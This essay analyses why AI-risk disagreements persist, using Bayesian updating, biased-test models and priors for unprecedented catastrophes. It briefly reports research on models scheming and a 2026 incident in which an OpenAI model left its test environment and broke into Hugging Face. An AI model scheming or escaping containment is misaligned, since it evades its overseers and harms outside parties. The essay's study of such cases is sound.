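# The parts of AI risk disagreement that experiments cannot resolve

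## What it means for an AI risk disagreement to be beyond experiment

Researchers, forecasters and philanthropists disagree widely about how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse of civilization on a similar scale. In a study that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2023 with 22 people of opposed views, one group put the chance by 2100 at 20% and the other at 0.12%. The argument reached the general press in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Only part of this gap concerns facts that experiments could establish, which matters in practice to anyone who funds work on AI risk.

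Public and private funders already spread their money over many projects. The Alignment Project, an international program for research on making AI do what people intend, chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications in its first round, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The projects draw on fields from mathematics to cognitive science, but they all serve one view of where the problem lies. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, compare AI to electricity and want effort to go mainly into the deployment stage. Daniel Kokotajlo's team, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI to radically transform the world within a decade, as both teams explain in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

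These disagreements are between rival worldviews. A worldview is a bundle of beliefs, methods and values that yields its own ranking of what to fund against AI risk. Holden Karnofsky, who brought the term into philanthropy in the 2016 essay *Worldview Diversification*, stressed that the parts are hard to separate because a worldview mixes uncertainty about facts, about morality and about how to handle uncertainty.

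A funder who finds more than one worldview plausible can pay for experiments that might show which is right, or hedge by splitting the budget across worldviews, as the large philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving does across its causes (*Worldview Diversification*). Suppose two worldviews look equally likely and differ over a single fact. Spending the whole budget on the program that the correct worldview favors does 100 units of good, and money spent on the other program does none. An even split does 50 units for certain. An experiment that costs a tenth of the budget and is sure to reveal the fact leaves enough money to do 90. If the same amount goes to an experiment that reveals nothing, an even split of the remaining budget does 45.

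With these numbers, the experiment is the better use of money whenever its chance of settling the dispute is above one in nine, so an experiment can be worth funding even when it will probably fail. But if no experiment can settle the dispute, that chance is zero and the funder gets nothing for the money.

### Three inputs to a decision

Whether an experiment can settle a dispute depends on what the dispute is about. The standard model of a rational agent, as the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* presents it, has two parts: the probabilities that a person gives to the ways the world might be, and the worth that the person attaches to each outcome. In *Risk and Rationality* the philosopher Lara Buchak adds a third, a function r that describes the person's attitude to risk and can differ from one person to the next. For a gamble that yields a better outcome with probability p and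 a worse one otherwise, the value is

worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome).

When r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected value. When r(p) is smaller than p, the person weights the better outcome by less than its probability, and so values the gamble less than a sure thing with the same expected value. Such a person need not be pessimistic about the odds.

Each of the three inputs can change a decision on its own. For example, one grant pays for a health program that is certain to save 100 lives. Another pays for safety research that saves 1,000 lives if a particular AI failure would otherwise happen, and none if it would not. Four people have read the same papers about the failure.

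| Person | Chance of the failure | Worth of each life the research saves | Rule for risk | Value of the research | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 20% | 1 | r(p) = p | 200 | Research |
| Tom | 5% | 1 | r(p) = p | 50 | Health program |
| Priya | 20% | 1/4, because these people are not yet born | r(p) = p | 50 | Health program |
| Karl | 20% | 1 | r(p) = p² | 40 | Health program |

Tom, Priya and Karl all decline to fund the research, and an observer could not tell from that choice alone which of them doubts the danger. Evidence that the failure is likely would persuade Tom to fund it, as Ruth does. Priya and Karl would fund it too, but only if the evidence were stronger. Ruth funds the research once the chance of failure passes 10%, Karl at about 32% and Priya at 40%, and no finding about the failure would change those thresholds.

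In public argument, these inputs are hard to tell apart. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, says in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) that appetite for risk is probably one of many reasons why some people take the odds of extinction more seriously than others. Strictly, appetite for risk should not change a person's estimate of the odds, as with Karl and Ruth, who both say 20%. But a person who calls the risk of AI unacceptable may mean that the probability is high or that they have a low tolerance for risk, and listeners often cannot tell which.

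### Where evidence acts

Experiments can change the probabilities people assign to claims. How far a result moves someone depends on their prior, which is the probability they gave the claim before seeing the result, and on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. For example, someone who thinks a claim is 1% likely gives it odds of 1 to 99, and a result with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises those to 10 to 99, or about 9%. A result with a likelihood ratio of 1 is equally probable whether the claim is true or false, so it doesn't change anyone's probability.

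People often take their priors from a reference class, a set of past cases in which the frequency of an outcome serves as a starting estimate for a new case. Both groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study drew on real history. The skeptical group relied on the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large mammals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

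A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view of the risk or of what to do about it. Two people in a dispute may have different cruxes. When the study's participants searched for cruxes that would resolve by 2030, the questions that would be most informative to the skeptics were largely different from those that would be most informative to the concerned group.

### A working test

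A non-empirical component of a dispute is a source of disagreement that would remain even if both people had seen the result of every experiment feasible before the decision. The residual disagreement is the disagreement they would still have at that point.

Nobody can carry out the test in full because it needs results that do not exist yet, so any answer is an estimate. The answer also depends on when a decision is due. A foundation that must commit its budget next spring can wait for far fewer experiments than one that will still be making grants in 2040, so the same dispute may be beyond experiment for the first foundation but not the second.

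The idea has a precedent in *Science and trans-science*, where the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg (1972) gave the name "trans-science" to questions that people can put to science but that science cannot answer. Others have since applied the term widely. *Vaccine Hesitancy in Japan*, for instance, uses it for a reluctance that better information about vaccines does not remove. A letter to the journal that published Weinberg's article, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, criticized his examples for mixing questions that scientific institutions can never answer with questions they cannot answer yet. Disputes about AI risk contain both kinds, and a question can pass the working test for different reasons.

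Values and attitudes to risk are not measurable facts, so experiments cannot settle disagreements about them. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) gives a clear example, a debate over AI companions reconstructed from two podcast interviews. Eugenia Kuyda argued that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. Andrew Huberman did not contest the measured reductions, but denied that comfort from an artificial partner counts as the good in question. A larger trial with better measures of loneliness would not resolve their disagreement. People do revise their values, but not because a measurement has shown the old ones to be false.

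Whether AI will kill everyone is a factual question, but the answer may become clear only when nobody can act on it. The International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the methods behind current AI, said a 10% chance of extinction within a decade did not seem unreasonable, and also that "Nobody knows how to estimate it". In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that scientific claims have to be open to proof or disproof.

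A flat prediction of extinction by a given date meets Khlaaf's demand, because it can be checked when the date arrives. A probability is much harder to check. Someone who puts the risk over ten years at 10% gives a safe decade a 90% probability, and someone who puts it at 0.1% gives it 99.9%. Ten safe years are only 1.11 times as probable on the low estimate as on the high one, so a decade of waiting would provide very weak evidence for the low estimate. Only the catastrophe itself would strongly favor the high estimate.

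The question is also hard to study with theory. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) sets out conditions that a formal model must meet to be informative about extinction from AI. Some simple models fail because none of their possible outcomes corresponds to human extinction, while models that meet every condition may be too complex to study rigorously. The paper concludes that such an extinction might be invisible to existing scientific methods. It leaves open the option of breaking the question into independent parts that simpler models can handle, which would make some parts testable early even if the whole is not.

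Elsewhere, tests already exist, and people dispute what the results mean. Safety researchers say an AI system is "scheming" when it covertly and strategically pursues goals its makers did not intend, and some have reported that five leading models, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, are capable of it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) questions how much such results establish, comparing them with earlier research that tried to show that apes could learn language. It asks for fewer anecdotes, proper control conditions, clearer theories and less talk of what a model wants or believes. More experiments with better controls would answer some of that criticism, but they would not alone produce an agreed theory of what scheming is. Without one, the two sides can continue to disagree about how strongly the same result favors one view over the other. Real incidents are no easier to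 interpret. Experts can see the same event as a sign of new autonomy or as a machine following its instructions, as WVPE's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026) illustrates.

The dispute between the two worldviews introduced earlier has the same difficulty on a larger scale. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* side calls its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic". It expects AI systems to begin improving themselves in a loop within two to ten years and to become profoundly more capable as a result. Narayanan and Kapoor say that this is not a crux for them, because the obstacles to powerful AI lie largely outside the technology, in products, habits and institutions. They think AI's effects would arrive slowly even if its abilities grew fast, and that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more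 skeptical of their position. An experiment that showed rapid self-improvement would therefore matter a great deal to the *AI 2027* side's case but, at least by Narayanan and Kapoor's account, hardly at all to theirs. They do accept that their claims would come under much greater strain if AI agents crossed certain thresholds for large real-world effects, and they are working on ways to measure when that happens.

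Questions about unprecedented catastrophes and disputed tests are empirical. Whether AI will cause an extinction has a factual answer, and so does whether a given model schemes, once people agree on what scheming means. These questions are unresolved only in practice, because the answer comes after the money has been spent or because people cannot agree in time on how to read the evidence. Questions of value and risk attitude would stay open even with unlimited time and perfect instruments. The term "non-empirical component" loosely covers all of these questions because a funder with a deadline must decide on each without an experiment that settles it.

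### How much of the dispute is of this sort

Koçak and colleagues used language models to extract arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast and compared about 7,500 pairs of opposed arguments on existential risk. They looked for root disagreements, those that would remain if the speakers settled all the others. Of these, 40.1% concerned cause and effect, 25.7% forecasts, 19.0% current facts and 11.1% values. Most root disagreements were therefore empirical, and Koçak and colleagues expect evidence and critical tests to narrow those over forecasts and causes.

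That is reasonable in the long run, but it leaves out the deadline, since evidence on a forecast about 2100 may keep accumulating until 2100. The percentages also count points of disagreement without weighting them by importance, and a single disputed causal step could account for most of the gap between 0.12% and 20%. The scheme has no separate category for attitudes to risk.

To the extent that non-empirical components dominate the disagreement about AI risk, money should stay spread across rival worldviews even if funders pay for every useful experiment. Deciding how far this applies requires measuring how much of the disagreement would remain once the results were in. The disagreement that matters to a funder is over what to pay for, and it can be much smaller or larger than the disagreement over probabilities. Ruth would still fund the research if her estimate rose from 20% to 60%, but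 she would switch to the health program if it fell from 12% to 8%.

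## How shared evidence narrows a disagreement, and when it does not

How much of a disagreement will outlast the experiments depends on what each result does to two people who start far apart. Bayes' rule is the name for the multiplication of odds in the previous section:

new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds.

Suppose that Maya holds the concerned group's forecast of 20% and Leo holds the skeptical group's 0.12%. Maya's odds of a catastrophe are 1 to 4, or 0.25, and Leo's are about 1 to 832, or 0.0012. Both then learn of a result that they agree is 100 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. This multiplies their odds by 100, raising Maya's to 25, a probability of about 96%, and Leo's to 0.12, or about 11%.

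Maya's odds were about 208 times Leo's before the result, and they still are, because the rule multiplied both by the same number. No result can change that ratio if the two agree on what the result means. Their probabilities can still move closer together, because very high odds all correspond to probabilities near 100% and very low odds to probabilities near 0%.

| Combined likelihood ratio of the evidence | Maya | Leo | Gap in percentage points |
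|---|---|---|---|
| 1/25 | 0.99% | 0.005% | 1 |
| 1 (no evidence) | 20% | 0.12% | 20 |
| 100 | 96% | 11% | 85 |
| 10,000 | 99.96% | 92% | 8 |

Reassuring evidence would bring these two together much sooner than alarming evidence. A ratio of 1/25 puts both below 1%, while it takes a ratio of about 7,500 to put both above 90%. As the ratio rises toward 7,500, the gap between their probabilities grows before it shrinks.

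Few single experiments are that strong, so agreement usually takes many results that mostly point the same way. Ten independent results that each favor danger by a factor of three have a combined ratio of 59,049, which takes Leo to 99%. If six favor danger and four favor safety by the same factor, most of them cancel out, and the combined ratio of 9 leaves Maya at 69% and Leo at 1%. Results that share a flaw are not independent and count for less than their number suggests. Much of the evidence about AI may also be unable to distinguish doom from safety until late.

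### The merging theorem

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem that seems to guarantee eventual agreement. It concerns two people who start with different priors and watch the same endless stream of data. If neither gives a probability of exactly zero to anything the other thinks possible, each can be certain that their forecasts of the rest of the stream will become arbitrarily close. Leo's 0.12% does not break this condition because it is above zero.

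Merging can be slow. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture on Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, simulates two observers of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One first expects heads on 11% of flips and the other on 89%. After 600 flips they are only about one percentage point apart on the next flip, but they still disagree more about longer stretches of the future. The largest gap between the probabilities they give any future event has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23, and halving it would take roughly four times as many flips. QuantEcon notes that a different theorem explains why these two merge, because each had given the coin's exact rate a probability of zero. Under Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, the observers are certain that their opinions will merge, but those opinions may not merge if the world is one they had ruled out.

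The condition is also more demanding than it looks. Suppose Maya and Leo watch a safeguard that might fail on any given day. Maya spreads probability smoothly over every possible failure rate, so she gives each exact rate, including zero, a probability of zero. Leo gives a 30% chance to the safeguard being perfect and otherwise agrees with Maya. A result proved by Nielsen and Stewart in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* implies that Leo must expect full agreement with probability 70% and complete opposition with probability 30%. If the safeguard never fails, the probability Leo gives to its being perfect climbs toward 100%, while Maya's stays at zero.

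On Nielsen and Stewart's account, Maya was not irrational to rule out a perfect safeguard. They argue that no principle of rationality tells people which possibilities to allow for, and that when the possibilities are numerous enough, everyone has to give some of them zero probability. This failure matters less in practice than it might seem, because few budgets depend on whether the safeguard will ever fail, and Maya and Leo would disagree only about that. They would still agree that it is very unlikely to fail tomorrow, or this year.

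### Agreeing on the data but not on the danger

A more serious limit is that the theorem covers only forecasts of the data. A funder wants to know about the danger the data are supposed to reveal, and people who agree completely on the forecasts can still disagree about that danger.

Suen (2025) offers a simple model of how this happens in *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation*. Every test score is the sum of the truth, a constant bias in the test and random noise. Applied to AI, the truth could be how dangerous a system is, in points on some scale. Averaging a very large number of scores removes the noise but cannot separate the danger from the bias, because every score contains the same sum of the two.

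Suppose Maya expects a danger of 50 and no bias, and is less sure about the danger (a standard deviation of 20) than about the bias (10). Leo distrusts the test. Leo expects a danger of 10 and a bias of 20, with standard deviations of 10 and 20. After endless testing the average score is 60. If a person sees no connection between danger and bias, Bayes' rule gives

final estimate of danger = first estimate + w × (average score − expected score),

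where w is the variance of the danger divided by the sum of the two variances, a variance being the square of a standard deviation. Maya expected a score of 50, so the surprise is 10 points. With w = 400/500, four fifths of the surprise goes to the danger, and Maya's estimate rises to 58. Leo expected a score of 30, so the surprise is 30 points. With w = 100/500, only a fifth of it goes to the danger, and Leo's estimate rises to 16. Leo now puts the bias at 44.

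Both are now certain that danger and bias add up to 60, so they will make the same forecast of every future score. Yet their estimates of the danger are now 42 points apart, up from 40. If the test was unbiased all along, the danger is 60, and Leo has not learned this because of a suspicion that the test was biased.

Leo could even move the other way. Suppose Leo thinks that bias tends to be larger where the danger is smaller, perhaps because companies with the least impressive systems exaggerate the most. If Leo puts the correlation between bias and danger at −0.8, the same scores lower Leo's estimate of the danger from 10 to 0 and raise the estimate of the bias to 60. Suen calls this "defiant learning". It cannot happen in the same model when everyone knows that the test is unbiased. The same scores can then move two people's estimates toward each other, but not in opposite directions and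 further apart, and everyone eventually learns the truth.

This trouble need not fade as people become surer of what a test measures, as Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) prove in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*. In a version of their main example, an AI system is either dangerous or safe, and a test that can sound an alarm may be run on it any number of times. Maya starts with a probability of 2/3 that the system is dangerous, and Leo with 1/3. Maya is 99% sure that the alarm will sound in almost exactly 70% of runs if the system is dangerous and 30% if it is safe. Leo is 99% sure that these rates will be almost exactly 72% and 28%. Each assigns the remaining 1% to the possibility that the alarm is unrelated to danger.

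Suppose the alarm sounds in 70% of a very long series of runs. Maya expected that rate from a dangerous system, so Maya becomes almost certain of the danger. Leo expected 72% or 28%, so Leo concludes that the test is uninformative and stays at 1/3. Had the rate been 72%, Leo would have become almost certain and Maya would have stayed at 2/3. Before the first run, then, each is about 99% sure of learning the truth and just as sure that the other will not. The disagreement persists even as the doubt about the test and the difference between 70% and 72% approach zero, provided each person's expectation is narrow enough to exclude the other's.

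People do lose faith in a measurement that departs from what they were told to expect, so Leo may be less unreasonable than he seems in throwing away so much data over two percentage points. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors looking for traces of a secret nuclear program. Residue at three sites would look like proof to them, but if they found it everywhere in the country, they would suspect their instruments. Similarly, people would soon doubt a test that found scheming in every AI model, however simple.

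The result has limits that matter to a funder. Telling 70% from 72% takes thousands of runs, and Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that when the doubt is small, beliefs can stay close for a long time before they diverge. The result also depends on the form of the doubt. In their standard case, people still come to agree if they treat large departures from the expected rate as vanishingly improbable, as a bell curve does, but not if they use a distribution with fat tails, which gives large departures more probability. Fat tails arise naturally when people are unsure of their own model of the test, as many are with tests for scheming. Still, doubts as large as Leo's in Suen's model are the more pressing problem, because they keep people in disagreement from the first result onward.

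The *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* camps expect similar scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, but disagree about what those scores show. In a joint essay for Asterisk, published in November 2025, both expected AI systems to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor, of the *AI as Normal Technology* camp, think benchmarks are poor measures of the abilities they stand for, so a perfect score does not mean that AI can easily take over the corresponding job. The *AI 2027* camp agrees that there is a gap between scores and ability but thinks it is smaller, and treats some benchmarks as important evidence of how soon AI will automate AI research.

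### Opposite readings of one result

People sometimes disagree even about whether a result should raise or lower a forecast. Suppose Maya gives a result a likelihood ratio of 3 and Leo gives it 1/3. Maya's forecast rises from 20% to about 43%, and Leo's falls from 0.12% to about 0.04%. Maya's odds go from 208 times Leo's to almost 1,900 times. Nielsen and Stewart prove that a result pushes two people's forecasts apart in this way exactly when the person with the higher forecast gives it a ratio above 1 and the other gives it a ratio below 1.

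Both people may be reasonable. In one of their examples, two polling experts learn which candidates have won the primaries. One expert considers the first party's nominee its weaker candidate and lowers the estimate of that party's chance of winning the election from 42% to 33%. The other considers the same nominee the strongest in the race and raises the estimate from 58% to 67%. The experts respond differently to the same news because they have different opinions of the candidate.

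An incident in July 2026 divided commentators on AI in a similar way. OpenAI reported that, during a test of hacking ability, one of its models had left its contained test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Straight Arrow, *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*). The blogger thezvi, in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, considered it above all a failure of alignment training, the part of training that should make a model respect its makers' intentions. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Hindustan Times in *‘Primarily a PR story’* that OpenAI was promoting the story because a technology that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful. In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Marcus took a position between these. He stressed that the system was following instructions and had set no high-level goals of its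 own, but still thought the event should be a "wake up call".

A worried reader thinks such a break-in is much more probable if training fails to keep AI systems within limits, and so gives it a ratio well above 1. Most of the skeptical comments fit a ratio close to 1 better than a ratio of 1/3. On that view, a capable program that was told to hack and had a hole in its enclosure would get out whether or not AI is heading for catastrophe. If Maya gives the incident a ratio of 3 and Leo gives it 1, her estimate rises to 43% and his stays at 0.12%, so the ratio of her odds to his still triples.

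A ratio below 1 requires a reason to think such incidents are more common in a world that avoids catastrophe. One possible reason is that small public failures lead to precautions. Straight Arrow reports that two members of Congress responded with a bill requiring developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut those systems down. Someone could therefore accept every fact in the worried side's account and become a little less afraid.

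Part of this dispute is empirical. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active in such incidents, whether the agents tried to deceive anyone and how training produced the behavior, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Answers would probably bring the two readings closer. But The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms of METR's inquiry into the break-in and limited it to one week of a two-month episode. METR's chief scientist also said that the AI models it used to analyze the records were often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning, which biased the analysis by an unknown amount.

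The argument continued after METR published its findings. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) wrote in October that three months of reporting had shown agents without proper restrictions taking a logical path to an outside server. Higgins objected to the word "hacking". Worried commentators could accept most of that description and still ask why the agents took that path.

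### The rule against predictable polarization

One objection to these models is that real polarization is often predictable, whereas a Bayesian cannot expect their own opinion to move in a particular direction. Their probability before a test must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold after it, weighted by how likely they think each one is, so if they expect the test to make them more worried, they should already be more worried.

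Suppose Maya puts the chance of a catastrophe at 20% and thinks an alarm has a 60% chance of sounding if one is coming and a 20% chance otherwise, a likelihood ratio of 3. Maya therefore expects an alarm with 28% probability, which would raise the forecast to 43%, and silence with 72% probability, which would lower it to 11%. The weighted average of those two forecasts is the original 20%. Suppose Leo starts at 0.12% and thinks an alarm has a 20% chance of sounding if a catastrophe is coming and a 60% chance otherwise. An alarm would lower Leo's forecast to 0.04%, but silence would double it to 0.24%. If Leo treats an alarm as reassuring, Leo must also treat silence as a bad sign.

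This rule gives a way to check whether an opposite reading is honest, because people break it if they would grow more confident whatever the test showed. In a 1979 experiment that Nielsen and Stewart describe, people on both sides of the death penalty debate read the same conflicting studies of deterrence, and each side became more convinced. That alone doesn't break the rule, since the two sides could have had good reasons to weigh the studies differently. They would have broken it if they could have foreseen that any such set of studies would strengthen their views.

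The rule applies only to what people expect of their own opinions. An outsider who knew that the test in Suen's model was honest could predict that the defiant version of Leo would move away from the truth, but Leo could not. The objection therefore does not refute the models, but it limits what they can be used to excuse. Narayanan and Kapoor try to be as evenhanded as the objection requires. Interest in their essay surged in 2025 after OpenAI's model GPT-5 disappointed many people, and they replied in AI as Normal Technology that a weak release was no more a reason to adopt their view than a breakthrough would be to abandon it. That amounts to giving both outcomes a ratio near 1, which is consistent, but it means that neither kind of news can test their view.

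### Agreeing in advance

A more practical reply is that people can agree before a test on what each outcome will mean. Maya and Leo would each write down how probable an alarm is if the danger is real and how probable it is if the danger is not. If their ratios of the first probability to the second are 3 and 1/3, they learn that they would read an alarm in opposite ways before either has a result to defend, and they can look for the assumption behind the difference.

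Acemoglu and colleagues provide some theoretical support for this. In one of the fat-tailed cases they analyze, the lasting disagreement between two people shrinks to nothing as their expectations about the test converge. Suppose both start at 50%. If one expects the alarm in 75% of runs on a dangerous system and the other expects it in 65%, then by the formula they stay about 6 percentage points apart forever. If they expect 75% and 70%, they stay about 1 point apart.

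Such an agreement helps only if the two sides expect different results, and with AI they often don't, at least in the short run. In July 2025, members of both camps met at a workshop hosted by CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University. According to Asterisk, they spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. They disagree wildly about the long run, but near-term events that both sides expect can't show which side is right.

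The two sides have to agree on both which view a result would support and how strongly. Narayanan and Kapoor do not consider self-improving AI a crux, but they grant that they would be more likely to be wrong if it were achieved. Both camps would therefore count it as evidence for the *AI 2027* view, but they would give it very different weight. If Maya gave such a result a likelihood ratio of 100 and Leo gave it 1.5, Maya would go to 96% and Leo only to 0.18%.

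Everyone must also be able to tell which outcome has occurred. The two camps have one clear agreement of this kind, which is that the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful if "strong AGI" is developed and deployed within a decade. Strong AGI here means AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, only faster and cheaper. But in November 2025 both camps thought it would probably not arrive before 2029, which is late for a funder with money to spend now. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that people would necessarily recognize artificial general intelligence even after someone had built it. They point out that the camps disagree about things that are observable today, such as how fast AI is spreading, and call for better measurement of the present. The camps are working together on metrics that could show earlier which future is coming.

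Finally, an agreement has to cover unexpected results and how the test is run. Leo discarded an alarm rate of 70% because it was not 72%. Agreeing beforehand that any rate above 60% counts as evidence of danger would have prevented that. Both sides also need to trust whoever runs the test and to see all of the records. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could not see all of the records.

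An agreement that meets all of these conditions stops new results from driving Maya and Leo further apart, but it does not change their starting forecasts. Leo would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 208 just to reach Maya's starting forecast.

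## Priors about catastrophes that have never happened

Maya and Leo could not have based their starting forecasts on a count of past AI catastrophes, because there have been none. Statisticians call this a zero-numerator problem. Dividing zero events by the number of years observed gives a risk of zero, which would mean that a first catastrophe is impossible, and any other estimate needs a prior.

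One common prior leads to a simple formula. Suppose a catastrophe has the same unknown chance of happening every year, and a person describes their opinion of that chance with a beta distribution, a family of curves set by two numbers, a and b. Such a prior carries the same information as having already seen a events in a + b trials, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) explain in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. With b set to 1, the estimated risk for the coming year, after n years without a catastrophe, is

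a / (a + 1 + n).

The value of n comes from the historical record, but each person has to choose a. Someone who chooses a = 1 starts by treating every yearly chance from 0% to 100% as equally likely, while someone who chooses a = 0.01 starts almost sure that the chance is tiny.

| Record | Estimate with a = 1 | Estimate with a = 0.01 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No years yet | 50% | 0.99% | 50 |
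| 10 safe years | 8.3% | 0.091% | 92 |
| 80 safe years | 1.2% | 0.012% | 99 |
| 1,000 safe years | 0.1% | 0.001% | 100 |
| 80 safe years, then one catastrophe | 2.4% | 1.2% | 2 |

Over eighty safe years, roughly the age of the electronic computer, the gap between the two estimates shrinks from 49 percentage points to about 1, but the ratio between them almost doubles. With more safe years, the ratio approaches 100, which is the ratio of the two values of a.

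The ratio matters to a funder because the expected benefit of preventing a catastrophe is proportional to its probability. Small yearly risks also add up. The first person's probability of at least one catastrophe from 2027 to the end of 2100 is 48%, and the second's is 0.65%. In the same model, Maya's 20% by 2100 corresponds to a ≈ 0.34, and Leo's 0.12% to a ≈ 0.0018.

A single catastrophe would bring the two estimates within a factor of two of each other, which no number of safe years can do. If the catastrophe were extinction, though, nobody would be left to revise the estimates.

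Statisticians have proposed several neutral values of a, which give different results. Winkler and colleagues discuss a new dye for medical scans that has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. Three priors commonly used to express ignorance give the next patient a risk of 0.6%, 0.3% and zero. Winkler and colleagues advise using real background knowledge instead. An older dye harmed 1.5 patients in 1,000, and a prior centered on that figure gives a risk of 0.022%. AI has no older version that both sides accept as comparable.

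Choosing a high number for safety can also backfire. The newborn daughter of one of the three statisticians was the first baby to test positive in a trial screening program, after about 13,000 correct negatives. A cautiously high estimate of the false-alarm rate implied a 1.8% chance that she was ill, while their best estimate implied 5.3%. Ignorance doesn't justify a high number either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal imagines someone who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and modestly gives Yellowstone a 5% chance of a giant eruption within 50 years. The scientific estimate is about 0.007%.

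Many people may not have a stable prior. titotal cites a survey in which members of the public gave a median probability of 2% for AI causing extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the researchers first mentioned rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million.

### Nobody survives to record an extinction

Human extinction poses a further difficulty because any historical record people can examine will be one in which humans survived, however dangerous the past was. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people therefore systematically underestimate how often catastrophes of this kind occur.

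*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses how long humans have survived to estimate the highest plausible risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids. If the yearly risk is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. At a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long is about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower.

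They then supposed that humans had to pass some further step, such as inventing writing, before anyone could study the record. In their simplest model, this at most doubles the upper bound on the risk. In a very dangerous world, the few species that reached that step would mostly have reached it early, so their records would be short. A long record becomes worthless as evidence only if the step always takes a long and nearly fixed time, which they consider implausible.

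Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, goes further and argues that survivorship makes essentially no difference. Long survival is evidence that events capable of ending all life are rare. But given that life survived, the true rate of such events is probably higher than the observed one. Thomas argues that these two effects cancel out, so the observed rate is a fair guide.

Even if Thomas is right, this offers little comfort about AI, mainly because the record is short. Eighty years without a catastrophe are only 2.6 times as probable at a yearly risk of 0.012% as at 1.2%. Ruling out 1.2% as firmly as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues rule out 1 in 14,000 would take about 1,100 safe years. They also say that their method gives no such guarantee for dangers that early humans did not face. For most of those 80 years, computers were too weak to cause a catastrophe, so a worried person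 can reasonably say that the relevant record has barely begun.

### The argument that these probabilities are "non-canonical"

Some skeptics conclude that nobody should give a probability at all. One podcast argument that Koçak and colleagues collected is that a valid estimate requires past occurrences and a known mechanism. The usual reply is that "P(doom)", a person's probability of an AI catastrophe, measures a degree of belief and not a frequency. But as Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out, this view of probability requires only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another, and both Maya's and Leo's are.

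*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, takes a position between these two. It accepts degrees of belief and Bayes' rule but argues that they cannot produce a single agreed probability of an AI catastrophe. It calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks give roughly the same value on the available evidence. Nobody has seen a giant asteroid hit Earth, but the chance of it happening is canonical because astronomers agree on how orbits work, and each new observation of an asteroid's path moves every reasonable estimate toward the same value.

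According to the post, people disagree about the mechanism itself in the case of AI. One theory holds that advanced AI will pursue the wrong goals and destroy humanity, and another that institutions will adapt and keep AI safe. Both fit everything that has happened so far, since neither implies that the world should have ended by now. The likelihood ratio between them therefore stays close to 1, and which theory someone finds more probable depends mostly on their prior.

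The next question in the post is whether an ideal reasoner would at least have the right prior. The best-known candidate is Solomonoff's, which treats each theory as a computer program and gives shorter programs more weight. In *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025), a program of length L bits gets a weight of 2^(−L), so each additional bit halves the weight.

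However, the length of a program depends on the programming language. Suppose the doom theory takes 20 bits and the safety theory 24 in a language that suits Maya's way of thinking. Maya then gives doom 16 times the weight of safety. If the lengths are reversed in Leo's language, he gives doom one sixteenth the weight of safety. Their odds then differ by a factor of 256, which is more than the factor of 208 between their actual forecasts.

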